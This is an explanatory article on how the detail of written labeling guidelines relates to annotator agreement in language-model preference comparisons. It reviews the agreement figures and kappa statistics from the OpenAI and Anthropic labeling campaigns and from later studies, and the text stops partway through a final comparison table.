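# How guideline detail affects annotator agreement in language-model comparisons

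## What is an agreement rate, and what counts as a detailed guideline?

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use human judgments to train their models and to test whether a new version is better than the old one. Many of these judgments are comparisons, in which a person called an annotator or labeler reads a prompt and two responses, sometimes more, and picks the best. Developers usually hire annotators through freelancing platforms or data companies and give them written instructions, which range from a single sentence to a long document with definitions and examples.

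Labelers often disagree, even when they work carefully. Published labeling campaigns report that two people make the same choice in roughly 60 to 77 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random. Better instructions could raise agreement, but labelers may then agree only because the guideline settled an open question arbitrarily. Both the benefit and the risk are hard to judge without defining terms, because "agreement" covers several measurements and a guideline can be detailed in several ways.

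### From a comparison to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their labelers first read two summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

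Other campaigns use other scales. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that makes annotators favor one response. Lambert says almost everyone then reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response before training, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better".

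The chosen and rejected responses train a reward model. This is a model, usually adapted from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The standard method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains. In both cases, the information about what people want comes from the labels.

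The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth, the way one treats the answers in a mathematics dataset. Labelers judge under instructions and time pressure. They may favor a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

Stiennon and colleagues printed one comparison that seven people had judged, which they hand-picked for its difficulty. In the original post, a bride-to-be wrote that she dreaded shopping for a wedding dress and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but missed the gist of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all seven labels gives a score gap of about 0.3, which is close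 to a tie. If a reward model receives only one of the seven labels, its training data includes which summary won but not how close the choice was.

### Why most comparisons get a single label

Reward models are usually trained on one label per comparison. Stiennon and colleagues generally collected only one "to maximize label throughput", and the practice has continued. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from a dataset with four labels per comparison and kept one at random to simulate typical data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a study of disagreement, used one dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler, and had to discard those comparisons.

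The reason is money and time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from a mix of human and automatic labeling, put the work at 10 seconds to 5 minutes per comparison and the cost at $0.10 to $0.70. At 50 cents a label, $50,000 buys 100,000 comparisons with one label each, or about 33,000 with three. A model can generate new pairs of responses on demand for very little money, so each second label uses money that could have gone to labeling a new comparison.

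The choice has some basis in theory. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that with a fixed budget, labeling many items once is better than labeling fewer items repeatedly, as long as the labelers' accuracy exceeds a threshold. Their experiments on image classification, partly with simulated labelers, supported this. The result applies only loosely to comparisons, because it assumes that every item has a correct label and that a labeler's error rate is the same for every item in a category. Some comparisons are easy, and others, such as a choice between two good poems, may have no correct answer.

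A single label can't be checked against another, so researchers have several people label a small share of the comparisons. In the summarization project, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. A published agreement rate is therefore an estimate from a sample, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, urges researchers to report confidence intervals with it. If the true rate is 73 percent, estimating it to within 5 points at 95 percent confidence takes about 300 shared comparisons, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,900. Differences of two or three points between campaigns can easily be noise.

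### Who agrees with whom

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. Researchers report it for three different pairings, often under the same name.

Agreement between labelers shows how much a label depends on who produced it. When agreement is low, a different labeler would often have trained the reward model toward the opposite preference. Careless work, vague instructions and real differences in taste all lower agreement, so the rate can't show which of them is the cause.

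Labeler–researcher agreement is the share of comparisons on which a labeler makes the same choice as the researcher who wrote the instructions. It measures how well the researchers have conveyed their idea of quality. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers rated poorly, so Stiennon and colleagues tracked this measure throughout their own project to avoid a repeat. The written instructions are only one influence on it. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, hired only people whose agreement with them passed a threshold, and dismissed the weakest performers, so a high rate is little evidence of how well the instructions worked on their own.

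Agreement between researchers serves as a benchmark. If the people who wrote the instructions disagree among themselves, labelers have no single standard to match. The benchmark can also change, since researchers in the same project agreed much more often on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of their disagreement probably came from oversights or unsettled criteria, although discussion also lets one person persuade the other.

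All three measures depend on how close the comparisons are. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe checking labelers against an expert as the industry's usual quality control and show why it is weak. Suppose 60 percent of people would choose response A. A careful labeler and a careful expert, each drawn from that population, agree 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a labeler who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50 percent of the time. If 95 percent of people prefer A, the careful labeler agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time, and the coin-flipper still agrees 50 percent of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that on three public datasets with many close comparisons, even an ideally informed inspector would need to check 100 to 500 of a labeler's comparisons to detect partial carelessness with reasonable confidence.

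Liu and colleagues propose giving labelers some comparisons twice and measuring how often they make the same choice. Their argument assumes that a careful person usually will. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, gives some reason to doubt this. Its instructions were only to give an overall preference, and when ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days, they favored the same response 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent for choices first marked "much better" and 59 percent for those marked "slightly better." The sample is tiny, but it suggests that labelers disagree with each other partly because their own judgments are unstable.

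### Raw agreement and kappa

Annotators sometimes agree by chance. Two people who choose at random between two options agree half the time, or a third of the time if "about the same" is added as a third option. Chance agreement rises when annotators choose one option much more often than the others. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives the example of a task in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Two people who guessed at random but chose that category 95 percent of the time would agree on 90.5 percent of items, so an observed agreement of 90 percent would be worse than chance.

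Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each kept their own overall rate of choosing each option but ignored the responses. The numerator of the fraction is how far the labelers' agreement exceeded this chance level, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded it. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the labelers agreed less often than expected by chance.

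| | Both labelers pick each option half the time | Both labelers pick the same option 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.23 / 0.50 = 0.46 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The second pair of labelers agree 17 points more often but have a slightly lower kappa. The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88 percent. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". When the shared verdicts were rebalanced to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88 percent.

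For comparisons, kappa depends heavily on how the choices are recorded. If the software shuffles the two responses and records each choice as "first" or "second", the choices split about evenly, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Suppose the second pair of labelers in the table always favored the newer of two models as their more common choice. Their choices give a kappa of 0.44 when recorded as "newer" or "older", but 0.80 when recorded by shuffled position. The treatment of ties also affects agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which the labeler or the researcher was indifferent, which presumably removed many of the closest calls.

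Campaigns with more than two labelers per comparison use statistics related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa averages agreement over all pairs of labelers and requires the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, allows missing labels, and can count a near miss on a graded scale as a smaller disagreement than a reversal. Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit for two labelers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), one of the few public datasets with several labels on each comparison, reports weighted kappa. It raised the figure by keeping the three most similar labels per comparison and dropping comparisons where even those three differed widely. Such filtering raises agreement without changing how any labeler judges.

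### What makes a guideline detailed

Guideline detail is how much guidance the written instructions give annotators for deciding which response is better, beyond the question itself. Length is a poor measure of it, since ten pages on how to use the labeling website don't explain how to judge quality. Detail depends on which of several parts the document contains, and an invented example helps to distinguish them.

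Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit because of scuffs on a wall. Response A is long and warm, explains ordinary wear and tear, and drafts a letter to the landlord. It also states that all landlords must return deposits within 14 days, which is true only in some places. Response B correctly says, in three dry sentences, that scuffs usually count as ordinary wear, that the rules vary by place, and that the tenant should ask for an itemized list of deductions.

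| Part of the guideline | Wording it might have here |
|---|---|
| Bare question | Which response is better? |
| Definitions | A response is accurate if everything it states as fact is true where the user lives. |
| Priority order | Accuracy comes before completeness, and completeness before tone. |
| Rule for hard cases | If only one response contains a false statement that the user might act on, choose the other. |
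| Worked example | A similar comparison about tax deadlines, with the correct choice and the reasons for it. |
| Per-prompt rubric | A good answer to this prompt explains ordinary wear and mentions an itemized list. |

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging responses, either to all prompts or, as in the last row, to a single prompt. A rubric made of yes-or-no questions is a checklist. Real guidelines mix these parts. The instructions in the summarization project described six qualities of a good summary, gave more weight to those higher on the list and included a labeled example, but stated that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another. Companies never publish most of these documents. Lambert names the 2022 instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT as one of the first public examples, and had to recover them after they were deleted. Any comparison of guidelines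 across campaigns can therefore use only the minority that were published.

Given only the question, one labeler picks response A because the tenant needs the letter, and another picks B because A states a false deadline. Both have followed the instruction. Given the definition, the priority order and the rule for hard cases, both pick B, provided they know or check that the 14-day deadline is not universal. A labeler who misses the error will still pick A, however carefully the guideline defines accuracy. If the guideline had ranked completeness first and left out the rule for hard cases, both labelers would probably have picked A and agreed just as well.

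Reliability is how consistently a measurement comes out when other labelers repeat it. Agreement between labelers measures reliability, and either ranking would have raised it for the tenant's question. Validity is how well a measurement tracks what the researchers want to measure, here how well the chosen response serves the tenant. Agreement cannot establish validity. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong, and James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

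## What did the first campaigns tell their labelers, and how often did the labelers agree?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of four campaigns in which they trained language models on people's comparisons. OpenAI ran three of them and gave labelers more written guidance each time, from a few bullet points to definitions with rules for exceptions. Anthropic gave its labelers a short instruction and otherwise relied on their intuitions. For each campaign, the companies reported how often two people made the same choice, but they didn't always pair the same kinds of people.

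### Bullet points and about a hundred examples

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. Labelers from the company Scale AI read each text with four continuations or summaries and picked the best. Showing four options made better use of the time labelers spent reading the text, but it also lowered the agreement expected by chance to 25 percent, so this campaign's agreement rates look worse than those from two-way comparisons.

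The instructions were short, at about 60 words for Reddit posts. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. For news articles, labelers also had to penalize quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. For happy continuations, they had to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to reject sexually explicit or offensive text even if it was cheerful. The instructions for summaries had no comparable rule for hard cases, so labelers had to decide, for example, whether a useful summary that added a detail was better than a faithful one that left out a main point.

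Besides written instructions, Ziegler and colleagues supplied about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. Because labelers learned from such examples, the researchers warn that their instructions for the fiction tasks "do not completely define the task". They also report telling labelers to penalize redundancy in summaries, an instruction missing from the printed bullet points.

Scale AI handled quality control. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark questions into its freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. This favored freelancers who agreed with the trusted labelers, and it tested them only on questions clear enough for the trusted labelers to agree on. Scale AI sometimes also checked freelancers' answers against a small number of the researchers' own labels.

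To measure agreement, the researchers had five people answer 5 percent of the questions. They then drew 100 of those questions, and two of the researchers answered each one.

| Who chose | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

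These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues give 38 and 46 percent as the rates at which researchers agreed with labelers, but the appendix gives them as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The appendix is probably right, because it lists each pairing separately with its margin of error, and the main text probably uses numbers from the wrong row. If so, the main text overstates agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries by 8 percentage points.

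With a chance rate of 25 percent, kappa for the researchers' agreement with each other is just under 0.5 on both tasks. For the labelers, it is 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries. The researchers had written the instructions and presumably shared a much fuller idea of what they wanted than 60 words could convey.

Even so, two researchers picked different options about four times in ten. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the task. Often every summary has some fault, so labelers must weigh accuracy against coverage, grammar and repetition, and honest people do this differently. Ziegler's team suggested asking labelers to describe a summary's problems instead of choosing between summaries. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

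On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 8 percentage points more often than they agreed with the researchers, though given the margins of error, that gap could be chance. The trained model's output is another reason to think the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not. The model copied whole sentences from the Reddit post 71 percent of the time. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of posts, and preferred the post's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to the human-written ones for 97 percent.

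Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick to spot and a fairly safe sign that a summary is accurate. Nobody had told the labelers to penalize it. Collecting labels continuously during training made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time.

### Six criteria and close supervision

Several of the same people ran the next campaign, the summarization project of 2020. This time Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches and worked closely with the labelers. They also prepared the instructions more carefully. Before drafting them for the other labelers, they judged many pairs of summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, and discussed the disagreements.

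The published excerpt lists the six criteria roughly in descending order of weight:

- essence: the summary represents the post well
- clarity: it is easy to read
- accuracy: it contains the same information as the post
- purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice
- conciseness: it is short and to the point
- style: it reads like the original

The researchers gave labelers no firm rules for trading off the criteria, and told them they would pick this up "through practice and feedback on our website". In the comparison about the bride-to-be, the summary that covered both of her worries does better on essence, the first criterion, while the other summary does better on accuracy, the third. A labeler who follows the order of the criteria leans toward the broader summary, but one who thinks a summary with a false statement should always lose could choose the other without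 breaking any rule.

The researchers settled some of these questions in training. They paid new labelers to work through a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons the labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, the researchers could show labelers cases where labelers had disagreed with each other.

The same team wrote much tighter rules for a different task, in which labelers scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions described what a 1, a 4 and a 7 looked like. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A list of frequently asked questions covered what the first few labelers had found unclear. Rules like these are easier to write for one quality at a time than for a comparison, which requires a single judgment on all of them.

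### One project, many agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on several sets of comparisons and found rates from about 60 to 95 percent. The margins of error are one standard error, so a 95 percent confidence interval is about twice as wide.

| Comparisons | Two labelers | A labeler and a researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from a small model without human-feedback training | 69 ± 2% | 77 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |
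| Training data as a whole | 72% | 73 ± 3% | – |
| Final evaluation | 73 ± 2% | 73 ± 3% | – |
| Hardest: two summaries from one model trained on human feedback | 60 ± 6% | about 65% (least proficient labelers) | about 65% |
| Easiest: a model's summary against the human-written one | – | about 85% (most proficient labelers) | about 80% |
| Comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other | – | – | about 95% |

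The project's headline figures, 77 and 73 percent, come from the first row. The researchers used those comparisons because they had labeled more of them than of any other kind. Across the training data as a whole, they estimate that labelers agreed with them 73 percent of the time. That figure better describes the labels that trained the reward model, and quoting 77 percent instead overstates how closely those labels matched the researchers' standard. The same appendix also gives 77 percent as the rate at which the majority of three labelers agreed with a researcher.

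The project's introduction is slightly off as well. Stiennon and colleagues write that labelers agreed with researchers nearly as often as researchers agreed with each other, but in the first row, labelers agreed with researchers a little more often than that. The margins of error are too wide to show which rate was higher.

In the first row, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time but with each other only 69 percent of the time, apparently on the same comparisons. Researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If the gap arose because researchers were more careful than labelers, that rate should have been above 77 percent. It may be low by chance because of a small sample, or the researchers may have labeled a somewhat different mix of comparisons.

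The rows for the hardest and easiest pairs are more informative about guidelines. Two researchers, who presumably knew the criteria as well as anyone, agreed on about 80 percent of the easiest pairs and 65 percent of the hardest. Labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time in the final evaluation, but only about 60 percent when both summaries came from the project's best model and were probably close in quality. The choice of which responses to pair is therefore one reason rates from different campaigns are hard to compare.

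### Definitions, priorities and exceptions

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI moved from summaries to responses to its customers' prompts. Customers asked for stories, advertisements, lists of ideas, translations and answers to factual questions, and some of their prompts were on sensitive topics. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons.

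Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers mostly chose people who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time on both flagging and ranking. As in the summarization project, the chosen labelers then went through training and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

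The published instructions define three qualities and list example behaviors for each. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful response corrects a false premise instead of accepting it. A harmless response doesn't give bad real-world advice or insult members of a group.

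Ouyang and colleagues then rank these qualities. In most cases, labelers should prefer the more truthful and harmless response to the more helpful one. They should make an exception only if all of the following hold:

- one response is much more helpful than the other
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the subject is not a high-stakes one, such as medicine, law or loan applications

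If two responses are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm a user. If they can't tell, they should mark a tie. For borderline cases, the researchers suggest that labelers ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers also admit that the trade-offs can be hard and ask labelers to use their best judgment.

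Under these rules, a labeler would choose response B for the invented question about the tenant's deposit. Response A contains a useful draft letter but gives a false deadline, while B is short and correct. A is much more helpful, but the exception does not apply because the tenant needs legal advice. The bullet points of 2019 and the six criteria of 2020 could not have settled the question as firmly.

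OpenAI told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluation of its models. For the reward model's training data, it told them to put helpfulness first. A labeler who followed the instructions both times could therefore have compared the same two responses and preferred one when labeling the training data and the other in the evaluation. An agreement rate would not reveal that the instructions had changed. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

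The researchers also made smaller changes to the instructions as they found points that were confusing or inconsistent. At first they asked labelers whether a response was potentially harmful, but they dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or was unsuitable for a customer assistant.

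The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same suppliers to see whether people outside the original team would like the model too. These labelers took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time.

Surprisingly, the unscreened group agreed more, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers report both rates but do not account for the difference. One possible reason is that the unscreened labelers produced no training data, so they probably spent their time on evaluations, which often compared models of very different quality. In comparisons with the original GPT-3, for example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 percent of the time. The two groups may also have worked under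 different priorities, since the researchers do not say which version of the instructions applied to either rate. The comparison gives no sign that the screening test raised agreement. The researchers had designed the test mainly to find people who were alert to sensitive content.

Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates quite high for such a complex task and compare them with the 73 percent from the summarization project. That figure measures agreement between researchers. The proper comparison is with that project's labelers, who agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. The two figures are so close that the conclusion still holds, but a reader could easily think that InstructGPT's labelers had matched the consistency of researchers on the same measure.

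In an anonymous survey, all 19 labelers who responded agreed that the instructions had made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Volunteers in a survey by their employer may have answered more favorably than the average labeler would, but their answers suggest that misunderstanding the task was not the main reason labelers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

Instructions can also affect a model in ways that agreement rates don't capture. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and the trained model sometimes hedged absurdly. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that no one could accurately predict the result. They suspect that the instruction partly caused this, but they did not test it, and they called for more study of how different instructions change the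 labels and the resulting model.

### Leaving the judgment to crowdworkers

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the model produced two responses, and the worker chose "the more helpful and honest response" and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response.

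The researchers added that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise largely let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They did not expect workers to check many facts. Workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which the researchers describe as one of the easiest falsehoods to expose.

Bai and colleagues give several reasons for not giving labelers a detailed guideline. They wanted to test training methods, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They also thought that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. If that is right, a detailed guideline would remove much of the labels' value.

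They also hoped that a large, varied dataset combining many people's judgments would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, intensively checked one. But early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the data.

The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations to decide whom to keep. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting discussions with the model would also judge its responses well. Writing was also quicker to assess than labels. They stayed in touch with the selected workers by email and in a chat channel, mainly to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems. Workers were selected for agreement with the researchers in both preceding OpenAI campaigns, but not in this one.

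Bai and colleagues later measured agreement between their researchers and crowdworkers at about 63 percent, which they call poor compared with the two preceding OpenAI campaigns. Of those two, only the summarization project has a directly comparable figure, 73 percent on its training data. The InstructGPT rates of 73 and 77 percent measure agreement between labelers.

The 63 percent is also a rough estimate, based on about 320 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way at 95 percent confidence. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. On the other hand, the dataset excluded every comparison for which the worker had marked the weakest available preference, which should have removed many close calls and made agreement easier.

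The short instruction may be only part of the reason for the low agreement rate. An Anthropic worker wrote the prompt and then chose between the two responses, while a researcher who judged the same pair later had to guess what the worker had wanted. In the OpenAI campaigns, labelers and researchers both judged texts that someone else had supplied, so neither group had this advantage. An Anthropic worker and a researcher could therefore disagree because only the worker knew what the prompt was meant to get, and a longer guideline would not have changed that.

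The table compares the four campaigns. The margins for InstructGPT appear to be 95 percent confidence intervals. Those for the two earlier campaigns are single standard errors, or consistent with them, so they look narrower than 95 percent intervals would.

| Campaign | Written instructions | Other guidance and selection | Choice | Two labelers | A labeler and a researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
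| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | A few bullet points | Examples labeled by the researchers, benchmark questions | Best of four (chance 25%) | 38 ± 2% | 44 ± 5% | 62 ± 5% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | A few bullet points | Examples labeled by the researchers, benchmark questions | Best of four (chance 25%) | 46 ± 2% | 38 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Six criteria in order of weight, no fixed trade-offs | Training with feedback, chat room, selection for agreement | Better of two (chance 50%) | 72% | 73 ± 3% (77 ± 2% on one subset) | 73 ± 4% on the same subset |
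| Ouyang and colleagues | Definitions, priorities and a rule for exceptions | Screening test, training, chat room | Ranking of four to nine (chance about 50% per pair) | 72.6 ± 1.5% (unscreened group 77.3 ± 1.3%) | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | "More helpful and honest", otherwise the workers' own intuitions | Selection for good writing | Better of two (chance 50%) | – | about 63% | – |

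## Do campaigns with more detailed instructions report higher agreement?

In the early campaigns, labelers with longer instructions tended to agree more often. But this trend is based on very few figures and doesn't continue in later campaigns. Published rates also differ for reasons unrelated to the instructions, such as which responses the researchers paired and how they counted ties.

### The early campaigns on one scale

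Because Ziegler's labelers chose among four responses, their raw rates aren't comparable with the later ones, but kappa removes part of the difference. If labelers choose each of k options equally often overall, expected agreement is 1/k, and the formula becomes:

kappa = (raw agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For Ziegler's labelers on Reddit summaries, this gives (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28.

| Campaign | Written instructions | Two labelers | A labeler and a researcher | Two researchers |
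|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | A few bullet points | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Six criteria in order of weight | 0.44 | 0.46 on the training data as a whole, 0.54 on one subset | 0.46 on the same subset |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Definitions, priorities, a rule for exceptions | 0.45 | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | One short instruction | – | 0.26 | – |

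Kappa between labelers rises from 0.28 to 0.44 as the instructions grow from bullet points to six criteria. It stays at about that level under the much firmer rules that Ouyang and colleagues wrote, but their prompts were also far more varied, which may have hidden an improvement.

Kappa between researchers barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.46. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they had little to learn from a longer version. Perhaps instructions and training bring labelers up to the researchers' level of agreement, while close calls and differences in taste keep the researchers from agreeing more. The table is consistent with this explanation but has only three figures for labelers and two for researchers.

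Anthropic's figure doesn't fit the trend. Its workers had less written guidance than Ziegler's, but their kappa with researchers was higher, at 0.26 against 0.17. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. With two options, converting percent agreement to kappa doubles the margin of error. Stiennon's researchers agreed 73 ± 4 percent of the time, so their kappa is 0.46 ± 0.08, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.30 to 0.62.

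The conversion also can't fully correct for the number of options. Suppose each summary has a weight, and labelers choose it with a probability proportional to that weight, which is how the Bradley–Terry formula extends to more than two options. If two labelers agree on the best of four 46 percent of the time, their agreement on pairs of the same summaries depends on how the four differ:

| The four summaries | Best of four | Average over the six pairs |
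|---|---|---|
| One stands out and the other three are equal | 46% | 62% |
| Each has about 2.6 times the weight of the next | 46% | 70% |
| Two are good and two are poor | 46% | 78% |

In the middle row, Ziegler's labelers would agree on pairs almost as often as Stiennon's, who reached 72 percent. The published rates don't show which row is most accurate. The rise from 0.28 to 0.44 is the main evidence that longer instructions are associated with higher agreement, but the switch to two options could account for most of that rise.

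### Later campaigns

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, gave labelers little instruction beyond asking which response was more helpful. The labelers, 18 researchers and students, compared responses from the team's Tülu models with each other and with ChatGPT's. They could look things up online, and they answered on a five-point scale that the researchers later reduced to A, B or tie. Agreement between two labelers was 72 percent on a sample of about 120 comparisons, with half credit when only one of them marked a tie.

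The same labelers also judged whether each response was acceptable on its own. For this question, Wang and colleagues defined an acceptable response as one that answers the request, has no significant errors and doesn't repeat itself. Agreement was 84 percent. The definition may have helped, but a yes-or-no verdict on one response is a different task from a comparison, and chance agreement may have been high. If labelers accepted 80 percent of responses, two people answering at random at that rate would agree 68 percent of the time.

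For *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students compare 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The paper's description of the task mentions three options (A, B or tie) but no criteria. The students' pairwise agreement rates were 76.7, 78.7 and 80.0 percent, higher than in most campaigns with far more guidance.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, to compare responses to these questions, and gave them a single paragraph of instructions. Labelers were asked to prefer the response that better followed the user's instructions, and to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They were also asked not to let the responses' length or order influence them, and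 to use the tie button sparingly. Pairs of labelers agreed on 63 percent of first turns and 67 percent of second turns.

The guideline for HREF, another test of how well models follow instructions, was longer. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, asked labelers to consider five questions: whether a response follows the instruction precisely, is helpful, uses natural language, and is accurate, and which response they prefer aesthetically. The guideline also gave two worked examples. In one, a one-line answer about a rifle is preferred to a rambling one. In the other, both responses miscalculate an average, and the closer one is preferred. The guideline doesn't rank the five questions, and the last one depends on each labeler's taste. Agreement was 67.0 percent, measured between each labeler and the most common choice of three others.

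*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, came closest to giving labelers a rubric for each prompt. GPT-4 listed up to five key features of a good response to the prompt, and Claude 3 Opus added five more. Student labelers read the lists, picked the five features they considered most important, and then chose a response. Agreement was 70 percent on helpfulness and 86 percent on harmlessness. The features were specific, but two labelers could pick different ones, so the procedure didn't settle which features should take priority.

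Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these rates. Three people judged each pair in their main check. If the 70 percent figure means that all three agreed on 70 percent of the pairs, then any two of them agreed 80 percent of the time on average, because with only two options, two of the three still agree on each remaining pair.

Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower task in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*. Labelers compared two answers to a worry about vaccines and chose the one that made better use of an opinion the reader already held. The researchers defined a good answer by five criteria and taught the task with nine explained examples. Labelers agreed 57.3 percent of the time in one round and 73.2 percent in the next.

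The table orders these campaigns roughly by how much guidance labelers received. The kappas are approximate because chance agreement depends on how often labelers marked a tie, which several campaigns don't report.

| Campaign | Guidance | Reported agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (Tülu) | Which response is more helpful? | 72%, with half credit for one tie | 0.37–0.44 |
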